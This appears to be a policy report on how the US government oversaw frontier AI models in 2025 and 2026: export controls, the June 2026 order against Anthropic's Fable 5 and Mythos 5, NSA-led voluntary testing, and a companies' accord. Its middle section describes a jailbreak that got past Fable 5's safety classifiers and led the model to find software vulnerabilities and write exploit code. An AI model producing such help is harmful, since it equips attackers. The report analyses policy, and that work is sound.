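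On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the compliance duties were due to begin, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it would rescind and replace the AI Diffusion Rule. It said the rule "would have stifled American innovation" and burdened companies with new requirements, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Nvidia and other companies had opposed the rule from the start, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). The law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* records that Kessler, the head of BIS, told his enforcement officials not to enforce it.

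An instruction not to enforce a rule does not repeal it. BIS promised to publish a formal rescission and later a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of GAO whether the press release counted as a rule, which would have made it subject to the law that lets Congress review regulations. The law firm Pillsbury said companies had to make their own risk-based decisions about compliance.

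On 26 February 2026, BIS sent the White House's regulatory review office a draft that would have rescinded parts of the rule, then withdrew it about two weeks later (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026). The bureau had apparently still not completed the formal repeal by mid-March 2026, ten months after the press release.

### What remains in law, and what ended the attempt

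Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, through an order that rescinded many of Biden's, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The revocation affected the instruments differently because they had different legal bases.

| Instrument | Legal basis | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Defense Production Act and IEEPA | Revoked in January 2025 |
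| Cloud customer identification | Executive Order 13984 and IEEPA | A proposal from January 2024, apparently never final |
| Reports on foreign customers' AI training | Executive Order 14110 and IEEPA | Part of the same proposal, now without the order behind it |
| Quarterly reports by American developers | Executive Order 14110 and the Defense Production Act | A proposal from September 2024, apparently never final |
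| Export control on model weights | Export-control law | Unenforced since May 2025, with no completed repeal by mid-March 2026 |

The revocation is enough to explain why the quarterly reports ended. The proposal was four months old when Trump revoked Biden's order, and AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed it as unfinished in mid-November. BIS had sent its first survey on time and received answers. The published documents show no sign of a dispute between NIST and BIS, or of either agency waiting for the other. BIS may still have the power to send such a survey, because an older executive order gives the Commerce Department its authority under the Defense Production Act, and the revocation left that delegation in place. As long as Congress keeps the Act in force,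 BIS lacks only an instruction from the president to ask the questions.

The cloud customer-identification rule rested on Executive Order 13984, which Trump had signed, and the revocation of Biden's order did not remove it. The Commerce Department took just over three years after Trump's order to publish a full proposal, and neither administration seems to have completed the rule since. Privacy objections and opposition from cloud companies are more likely causes of the delay than any division of labour between agencies, especially as BIS handled the rule almost alone.

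The division between NIST and BIS therefore didn't cause the failure, but it was never properly tested either. NIST had no formal say in the thresholds, and BIS dropped the reference to NIST's testing guidance. NIST's specialists also had no formal role in helping BIS with the hardest technical question, which was how to recognise a training run from a cloud provider's records. If Biden's order had survived, these weaknesses would probably have shown up within a year or two, as the fixed thresholds became outdated and BIS received test results it could not compare.

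The two rules BIS proposed in 2024 might have survived only a few months longer if it had finished them before January 2025. Final regulations are harder to repeal than proposals are to abandon, since an agency normally has to go through another public procedure. But the diffusion rule was already in effect, under a statute unrelated to Biden's order, and Kessler stopped it with an instruction to his staff.

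## The June 2026 export-control order against Anthropic's models

In a private letter on 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick forbade Anthropic to give any foreign national access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a license. The order went much further than the control on model weights that Kessler had told BIS not to enforce thirteen months earlier. Anthropic switched both models off worldwide that night, and Lutnick withdrew the order 18 days later. The government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. CAISI, which is also part of the Commerce Department, had the skills to check the security problem behind the order, but no published procedure required anyone to ask it.

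### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that read each exchange and block apparent requests for help with hacking. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately set the classifiers to block many harmless requests as well, so someone who got slightly past them would reach only tasks that were probably harmless.

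Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power, soon found a jailbreak, a way of getting past the safeguards. Their prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon told senior officials about the jailbreak on the evening of Thursday 11 June, according to *Lessons Being Learned with Fable* in the newsletter keepingpacenews. On Friday Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had a series of tense calls with the administration, according to Cai and Haslett's (2026) Politico article, *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon.

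The order required a license before Anthropic gave either model to any "foreign person", wherever that person was, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story reprinted in News Times. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. American users could legally have kept using the models, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone. The cloud customer-identification rule that BIS proposed in 2024 would not have helped much, because it dealt with who holds an account, and an American company's account may serve hundreds of foreign employees.

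Over the next two weeks Anthropic's technical staff met officials repeatedly, including in person at the Commerce Department on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, that allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 without a license to the organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The version with fewer safeguards came back first, presumably because the government knew exactly who would use it.

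Lutnick lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own count, blocks Amazon's technique over 99 percent of the time, though it also blocks ordinary coding requests more often. Lutnick wrote that the company had also agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity to the government and work with it on "protocols and standards and releases", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. The promise to work with the government extends to future models, which the order had never restricted.

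### How an is-informed letter works

An is-informed letter is a private notice from BIS telling one company that it needs a license, and it usually has a narrow target. The Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, and Just Security notes that broader public restrictions often follow.

| | Is-informed letter | License decision | Public rule |
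|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | The company that receives it | The applicant | Everyone who exports the item |
| Other departments | No formal sign-off, according to Kessler | State, Defense and Energy review the application | An interagency process when BIS identifies an emerging technology |
| When it takes effect | At once | When BIS decides the application | On the date in the published rule |

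A company that receives such a letter can still apply for a license. Anthropic would have applied through BIS's ordinary online portal and mentioned the letter in a box for additional information, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. The requirement would have lasted until BIS revised or rescinded it.

One of the two provisions Lutnick relied on, 15 CFR 744.22(b), lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to a "military-intelligence" use or user in certain countries, including China and Russia. But Lutnick's order applied to every foreign national, including British and Canadian citizens. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm's export-control lawyers, finds some factual basis for the risk in the models'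 reported hacking abilities, but no precedent for using that risk to justify a requirement covering every country and use.

The other provision, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act and authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026) to ask whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that they understood the same section to require. A month later Kessler told Congress that no interagency review was necessary. His explanation was about is-informed letters in general, and it does not settle whether the department could skip that process when it relied on this provision.

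Both provisions apply only if something has been exported. When someone uses Fable 5, they send a prompt over the internet and get an answer, while the model's weights stay on the company's servers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, BIS did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that its members thought BIS did not yet have the power to control it.

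The government could respond to this objection in two ways. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that the regulations define technology to include information needed to develop controlled items, such as equipment and software for cyber attacks. A model's output could be such information, and the user plainly receives it. The government could also point to distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on huge numbers of another model's outputs and so acquires some of that model's abilities without seeing its weights.

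Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds both answers weak. Lutnick restricted whole models and did not name any dangerous outputs or the controlled items they would help to develop. On distillation, BIS does not consider it an export to show a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein calls the legal authority plausible. That authority seems strongest for the weights themselves, which ordinary users never receive, and weakest for cutting off those users, which was the order's main effect.

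BIS had a more public option. Mayer Brown's lawyers suggest that it could publish a control in a temporary category of its list once it has identified the technical features that worry it. Every developer would then know which models were affected. Someone would have to define those features precisely enough for developers to test for them, which is much closer to CAISI's work than to a licensing officer's.

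### What CAISI tested, and when

At a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing on 14 July, Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, asked Kessler about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the problem with the White House. According to S&P Global, Kessler said the order "wasn't based on a phone call". He said the department had acted on "our evaluation of the risks". That statement and his remark that assessment is CAISI's job suggest that CAISI tested the models and the department acted on its findings, but he did not say either.

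Transformer describes CAISI as only "peripherally involved". Its director at the time, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do, and he held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials on the Monday after the order. But Politico named nobody from CAISI among the officials who took part in the first discussions, who included Lutnick, Kessler, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

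These accounts are compatible. CAISI could have tested the model, as Kessler implied, while senior officials based their decision mainly on Amazon's report. Whether they did depends on what CAISI had tested before 12 June, and there is little evidence about that. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and its own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and that none of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic did not name the US agency.

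A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had also approved the release, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. If so, the department banned a model that the government had cleared a few days earlier, but no official seems to have confirmed the approval. Transformer reports an apparent CAISI test days before the shutdown, but the launch was only three days before the order, so the test could have come before or after it.

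Anthropic said in its post of 30 June that CAISI's researchers had tested both the earlier safeguards and the new ones and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is the best evidence that CAISI examined the new classifier before Lutnick withdrew the order, but it comes from the company that most wanted the order withdrawn. It also leaves open whether CAISI tested the earlier safeguards before 12 June or only during the negotiations.

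CAISI does not seem to have published anything about these tests, but because of the June halt on publication, the lack of a published report is not evidence of what it found. The passages of Lutnick's letters that reporters quoted do not mention CAISI either. In the letter of 26 June he wrote that the department had evaluated "diversion risks" and that he had found the safeguards appropriate, but it is unclear whether he had a CAISI report when he wrote it.

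Even a very favorable report from CAISI would not have proved the order wrong, because safeguards can be very strong overall and still have a narrow gap, and officials were worried about a particular gap. CAISI would have had to assess specifically how much a hacker could gain from Amazon's technique.

BIS also wants more technical staff. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, his written testimony for the July hearing, Kessler (2026) asked for $11.7 million and 38 positions for engineers and other specialists who would make technical assessments to support enforcement. The increase is larger than CAISI's yearly appropriation. These specialists would work on everything BIS controls, so few of them might test an AI model. But Kessler did not mention CAISI in the testimony, and his request included no money for the two bodies to work together.

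### Whether the jailbreak justified a shutdown

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the administration's most detailed defence. According to Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said a trusted partner had shown that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and obtain something close to a working cyber weapon. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only when the company refused. A senior official similarly complained in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that Anthropic had not taken the request seriously enough.

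The best argument for the order is caution, and it holds regardless of who behaved well during those calls. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless argues that if a jailbreak might give foreign hackers a powerful new tool, the government should stop access first and settle the technical dispute afterwards. Stopping access first is safer because the government can lift a mistaken suspension within days but cannot undo an attack.

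Anthropic responded that the order would prevent little. When it gave other models the same task, it found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including its much smaller Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic argued that if a jailbreak this narrow justified recalling a model, no developer could release one, because every safeguard now in use has similar gaps. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company.

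Anthropic chose the models and ran the comparison itself, so an independent repeat would be more convincing. CAISI was well placed to do one, since it compared models similarly when it assessed GLM-5.2 the following month. Running a few prompts on half a dozen models would have taken much less time than a full assessment, and officials would have learned whether Fable 5 gave a hacker anything new.

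That result would have been decisive only if officials thought novelty mattered. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes between restricting a model because it adds to what an adversary can already do and because it has a dangerous ability at all. Anthropic's comparison is close to a complete defence under the first rationale but irrelevant under the second, which would leave nearly every advanced model open to control.

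Hoefer adds that the second approach is easier to administer, because officials do not need to know what every other model can do. An enforcing agency without good technical advice is therefore likely to end up using the broader restriction, whether or not anyone has decided it is the better policy. He also points out that the government has no published standard for which CAISI findings lead to which restrictions.

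For now, companies are drafting something similar themselves. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. Amazon's discovery would score very low on the first measure if Anthropic's comparison is right. These measures are sensible, but developers have an interest in a scale that rates most jailbreaks as minor, so a government body should at least help write it.

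The jailbreak may not have been the whole reason for the order. Hoefer mentions single-source reporting that officials also feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised this with it. According to a Washington Post report summarised in Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos*, the conflict began before Fable 5 was public, partly because Anthropic had added 150 organisations to Project Glasswing on 2 June. Others suspected the order was retaliation for Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A better classifier would have fixed the jailbreak but would not have addressed these other problems.

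### The voluntary route after the order

OpenAI had a similar experience, though no one has reported that it received an order. At the government's request, it delayed the full public release of GPT-5.6 and on 26 June offered the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it shared with the government. OpenAI called this a short-term step and the strongest path to a wider release in the coming weeks. It also said it did not believe such a process should become the long-term default (Gold, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, CNN).

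Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he did not like "the government picking the customers". A test can show what a model will do for a hacker, but it gives officials little basis for deciding whether one bank deserves access before another. Even with excellent test results, they can favour some companies over others. According to Transformer, CAISI was only marginally involved in the decisions about GPT-5.6 as well.

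At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera, a California Democrat, praised Anthropic's cooperation but asked what would make the next developer come forward. Testing before release is voluntary under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump had signed ten days before Lutnick's first letter. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the executive order's process. His argument has some force, because a voluntary system with no consequences depends on goodwill, and a company is more likely to submit a model for testing if it has seen a competitor lose its newest product for 18 days.

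But Anthropic is an awkward example of what happens to companies that avoid the voluntary route. By its own account, it had worked with several agencies for weeks on the approach behind the executive order and had let government testers attack Fable 5 before launch. Officials dispute how well it cooperated after Amazon found the jailbreak. According to Fox Business, they also say they had warned Anthropic that this release would be the first test of the new order. Still, another developer could reasonably conclude that submitting a model for testing offers little protection against a letter from BIS. The threat of a letter would be a stronger incentive to volunteer for testing if companies knew which results would protect them.

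Members of both parties disliked the method. Gregory Meeks of New York, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the department was making major policy through private letters to single companies instead of writing rules that apply equally to everyone. Representative Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler told him that more regulation did not necessarily mean more national security. Kessler has a point about slow and badly written rules, but the order had regulated two models more tightly than any public rule.

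The June letter from the four House members was more technical. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, was its lead author, and Jay Obernolte, the Republican who wants to write CAISI into law, also signed it. The members asked which agencies and outside testers had prepared the evaluations behind the order, whether other models had the same ability, and whether the department had measured them all by the same standard. A CAISI report attached to Lutnick's letter would have answered most of these questions.

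### Speed, reasons, review and appeal

The Commerce Department acted less than a day after Amazon's warning. CAISI spent 22 days on GLM-5.2, longer than the whole order lasted, and officials could not have waited that long if the danger was real. But a written procedure could have let BIS suspend access immediately and given CAISI a few days to report whether the jailbreak worked and what it added to existing tools. The suspension would then have lapsed unless BIS gave reasons for keeping it.

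Reuters reported that Lutnick had cited an unacceptable risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, while Bloomberg reported that he had given no basis for the restrictions. Both seem fair, because he apparently repeated the regulation's legal test without giving supporting facts. Anthropic had to work out from conversations which flaw it was supposed to fix. Meanwhile, its foreign employees could not legally use the models, and Rozenshtein points out that some of them may have been the researchers best able to fix the flaw.

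The order also did not go through interagency review, which could have brought in the Energy and Defense departments and their own technical experts. Lutnick imposed the restriction, judged whether Anthropic had done enough, and lifted it. In his letter of 26 June, he reserved the right to change the terms again. At no stage did CAISI have a formal way to raise disagreements with him to anyone except its own superiors, who also worked for him.

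Anthropic had little prospect of an effective appeal. A license application would have gone to the department that had just imposed the restriction, and the four House members were still asking what criteria it would use and who would decide. The courts offered limited help because the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the usual judicial review of federal agencies. A challenger has to show that the department exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution, not just that the evidence was poor.

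On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada that had built its platform on Fable 5, asked a federal court in Washington to overturn the order as beyond the Commerce Department's authority. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, which probably left the court with little to decide. There is therefore still no clear ruling on whether using a model over the internet counts as an export, and BIS could send another developer the same letter.

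Kessler told the July hearing that the restrictions were a step towards objective standards for the whole government (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*). Asked whether public rules for evaluating frontier models would follow, he said, "I think that's going to happen." He referred companies in the meantime to the voluntary framework that agencies were still writing under Executive Order 14409.

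## The voluntary testing framework under Executive Order 14409

The framework that Kessler recommended to developers comes from section 3 of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. That section gives most of its technical authority to the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon agency that intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes. The order mentions neither CAISI nor BIS.

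### What section 3 assigns, and to whom

Three departments lead the work: the Treasury, the Pentagon (through NSA's director) and Homeland Security (through CISA, which helps defend civilian government networks). They had 60 days, until 1 August, to produce a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and a voluntary framework for developers. They had to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the commerce secretary (through NIST's director).

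NIST's role then shrinks. The order tells the departments to determine the threshold for a "covered frontier model", but then assigns "such a determination" to NSA's director, who must consult the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, CISA's director and, where appropriate, others at the Pentagon. Commerce is not on this second list. The Congressional Research Service's summary of the tasks names NIST among the agencies for the framework but not for the benchmark.

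It isn't clear what the order has NSA's director determine. Read literally, its wording refers to the threshold. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the engineer Mingyan Liu takes it to cover both the threshold and the verdict on each model, and objects that nobody outside would catch a mistake. Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) says the director decides when to share assessments with developers. Liu's reading is probably closest to what happens in practice, because somebody has to apply the threshold and the order names nobody else.

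Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days and help them choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, to receive the model early. The 30-day period precedes the release to those partners, though news reports usually describe it as a review before public release. The order sets no minimum, so a developer that offered three days would still comply. It also contains no procedure for a model that does badly in testing.

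Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models, but it does not promise that the government won't restrict them. Section 5 leaves every department's existing legal powers intact, including BIS's power to require export licenses, so the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic ten days later did not breach the order. It also says that the order creates no rights anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer that felt forced into the review could not rely on section 3(c) in court.

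The order's only instruction about prosecution requires the attorney general to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers or steal data. The order sets no penalty for a developer that doesn't share its model before release.

### A secret capability threshold and a public compute threshold

A company planning a model with 2 trillion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training data can calculate its compute before it rents a single chip:

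6 × (2 × 10^12) × (10 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations

It will cross a threshold of 10^26. The company also knows that with 8 trillion tokens it would finish at 9.6 × 10^25 and escape the rule, which is a problem with any publicly known threshold.

A developer can't make such a calculation for the NSA's threshold. It can run public hacking benchmarks on its model, but it doesn't know how those scores relate to scores on the classified benchmarks. The newsletter writer hightechir points out in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that a developer can learn whether its model is covered only by engaging with the government. The law firm Paul, Weiss warned that the government might never release the benchmarks.

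| | Public compute threshold | Classified cyber threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Who can predict whether it applies | The developer, before training | Officials, once there is a model to test |
| Who can check the result | The developer, the data centre's owner, or an auditor with their records | People with security clearances |
| How it changes | By a published amendment, often after public comment | By a decision inside government, possibly without notice |
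| How a developer might avoid it | Train just below the line | Submit a weakened version, or nothing |

NSA can also assess a model whose developer never volunteers it. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, wrote in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026), "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." The label carries no legal duty, but it would be useful to a BIS official who wanted grounds for restricting a model, and the developer could not see the evidence behind it.

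Secrecy has advantages. Published test questions end up in training data, so a high score may only show that the model has seen the answers. A cyber benchmark might also rely on unpatched software flaws, and publishing those would help attackers. NSA can also revise its test as soon as models outgrow it, whereas a compute threshold such as 10^26 operations stays in a regulation for years.

These are mostly reasons to keep the test questions secret, though, not the standard. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on private software-engineering problems and published the result. NSA could say publicly that a model is covered if it can, for example, break into a well-defended network without human help, and still keep its test networks secret. Outsiders could then at least argue about whether the standard was right. They could also ask why it had changed, which matters because a secret standard can change for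 a good technical reason or because a company complained.

### What is known of the framework

The administration finished the framework on time but did not publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported on 3 August that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework. A White House official acknowledged this difference but said the administration need not share a document widely merely because it is unclassified. According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), the framework was still unpublished on 13 October, and in November the administration refused to release key documents about it.

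The public's information comes from people whom officials briefed at the White House on 4 August. According to their account in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks. They said the framework does not clearly define either of the last two conditions. It is also unclear how these conditions fit with NSA's cyber threshold. The state of the art also changes, so a model could meet that condition in August and fail it in December because a competitor had released something better, even though the model was no less dangerous.

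The framework leaves out open-weight models and expressly does not restrict them after release, so it does not cover the Chinese models that worry Washington most. Joseph Hoefer, the lobbyist who had written about the Anthropic order, told Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for them. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026), an article in the Daily Signal, reports that officials told companies they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. That could work for an American developer willing to submit its weights before posting them, but it would do little about a Chinese one.

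During the review, the models stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them, and, according to Axios, "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, interprets "employees" as the developer's own staff. If she is right, the framework would restrict companies' internal use of unreleased models, which most earlier proposals did not address. But the order refers to protecting models from insiders when the government has access to them, so the limit may apply only to government employees.

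Officials also asked for versions as close to launch as possible. A finished version lets them test the safeguards the public will encounter. But by then the developer's staff may have been using the model for months, and the company will have customers waiting and be reluctant to make changes.

The list of participants is uncertain too. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended the 4 August meeting, and other reports add Google. Nolan writes that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, and the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists the six large ones as taking part. Three weeks later, NSA's deputy director would not say which companies were participating, but did say that the agency wanted access to "all"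 the models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). That goes well beyond the framework, which is for the most advanced closed models.

### CAISI's part in the reviews

In May, before the order, CAISI was already doing much of what section 3 describes. CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, when it announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on a page that the Commerce Department soon deleted. Developers often gave it versions with reduced safeguards or none. The agreements allowed testing in classified environments, and specialists from other agencies could take part through a task force that CAISI convened. Lutnick had made the centre the industry's main point of contact for testing.

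In May, intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department were already at odds over who should evaluate models, according to a Washington Post report cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role in voluntary AI* (2026). The order settled the dispute largely in the intelligence agencies' favour. A national-security memorandum that Trump issued three days later mentions security officials but not CAISI in its section on AI threats, according to the Wall Street Journal's report in the Hindustan Times.

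It is not public whether CAISI tests the models that companies submit under the framework. Axios's sources said only that various officials, rather than a single agency, would conduct the reviews. CAISI's two July assessments covered open-weight Chinese models, the kind the framework excludes, while security officials prepared to review closed American models in private. Nobody seems to have announced this division as a policy, and it may only reflect which results were safe to publish.

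### Whether the threshold belongs with NSA or CAISI

NSA is the better choice for designing the hardest cyber tests because its analysts see how foreign governments break into networks, which defences work and which flaws remain unpatched. A tester without that information might score a model highly for reproducing attacks that any competent defender already stops, and miss a modest-looking ability that a foreign hacking team lacks. NSA also has secure computers and cleared staff, and it can pay for far more testing than an office with $10 million a year.

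The case for letting NSA alone decide where the threshold lies is weaker. NSA breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones, so it has its own uses for a model that finds software flaws. The order also gives it a part in a new clearinghouse that will find flaws and coordinate patches, which could conflict with its interest in exploiting them. Foreign customers may also be uneasy if an American intelligence agency gets a model a month before anyone else. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who has co-sponsored a bill on frontier AI, told Fortune that oversight "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned".

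CAISI's methods are easier to question because it has published them. Readers could see that its score for GLM-5.2 differed between two July documents, but nobody outside government could spot such a discrepancy in a classified benchmark. Developers have also given CAISI versions of their models with weakened safeguards for years. They might do the same for NSA, particularly if they want government contracts, so developers' trust is a somewhat weaker argument in CAISI's favor than its openness.

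The clearest gap in the order is that NSA's threshold measures only cyber abilities. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall below it. CAISI's mandate includes biological and chemical weapons, and the Department of Energy has expertise in nuclear ones. The leaked definition refers generally to national security risks and may be meant to cover such models, but the order assigns nobody to build a benchmark for them.

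Making CAISI responsible for the threshold would be risky now, because it has no statutory basis or permanent director and reportedly answers informally to a White House office. CAISI and NSA could share the work. CAISI could publish an unclassified practice test and a description of the abilities that make a model covered, while NSA could keep the classified test and check how well practice scores predict its results. Developers would have a reasonable idea of whether their models would be covered, although some would train to the practice test.

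As a different check, Liu proposes that research centres working under long-term government contracts, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, serve as independent assessors, with federal agencies keeping the final decision. She also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners. The centres don't depend on AI developers for money, which is an advantage over auditors that the developers hire. But many depend on the Defense Department, which includes NSA, so they would be better placed to resist a developer than to contradict NSA.

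### Whether the framework is licensing in practice

Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the fullest case that the voluntary framework amounts to licensing. Its publisher, the Center for American Progress, is a persistent critic of the administration. Conner points to the sequence of events. The Anthropic order and OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 both came within four weeks of Trump's disclaimer of licensing. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. OpenAI did not need a license, but it waited for this permission before launching the next day.

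Writers with different politics reached the same conclusion. *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) appeared while GPT-5.6 was still waiting. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, told Fortune that the administration was heading for something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's policy. hightechir notes that early access for trusted partners is commercially valuable, so refusing to take part puts a company at a disadvantage even if BIS does nothing.

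The administration answers mainly by citing the text of section 3(c). Companies choose whether to submit a model, and no rule forbids them to release one without review. Officials also say they are talking to many more developers than the three largest. The administration is right about the law, but its description of the incentives is less convincing, because Kessler himself told Congress that companies that ignored the process now knew what BIS could do to them.

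Much of the evidence that the framework amounts to licensing comes from June and July, before the framework existed. The export controls used a separate legal power, and the GPT-5.6 delay may have been an improvisation that the framework was supposed to replace. If a company released a covered model without review and faced no consequences, that would be strong evidence for the administration's claim that review is voluntary. Such a case would be hard to identify, though, because outsiders aren't told which models are covered.

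The arrangement may give developers even less certainty than licensing would. A licensing law would normally set out what a company must show, how long the agency has to decide and how to appeal, and a company could rely on its license once it had one. The framework gives developers none of this. According to TechCentral.ie, Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by former Google chief Eric Schmidt, said that the United States lacks a "statutory, predictable process" for evaluating frontier models, and that a framework covering only closed models "concentrates the uncertainty" on a handful of companies.

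Conner worries about favouritism. Officials could secretly make one political party's committee a trusted partner and leave out the other, or delay one developer while its competitor launched. He has no evidence that either has happened, and he accepts that restricting Anthropic's models may have been legitimate. But published criteria would make favouritism much easier to detect.

### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

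The administration added a second voluntary arrangement on September 29, when Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord concerns how companies control their models, not how the government tests them. Microsoft, which had attended the August briefing, did not sign.

Each company accepted four layers of control, which the law firm Crowell & Moring describes in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The first is a set of internal controls that monitor models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers during training and use, and stop the models from hacking other systems. The second is an internal team that checks whether the controls work, the third is an outside auditor or evaluator, and the fourth is an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure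 the company fixes any problems. Unlike the NSA threshold, the Accord covers biological and chemical risks.

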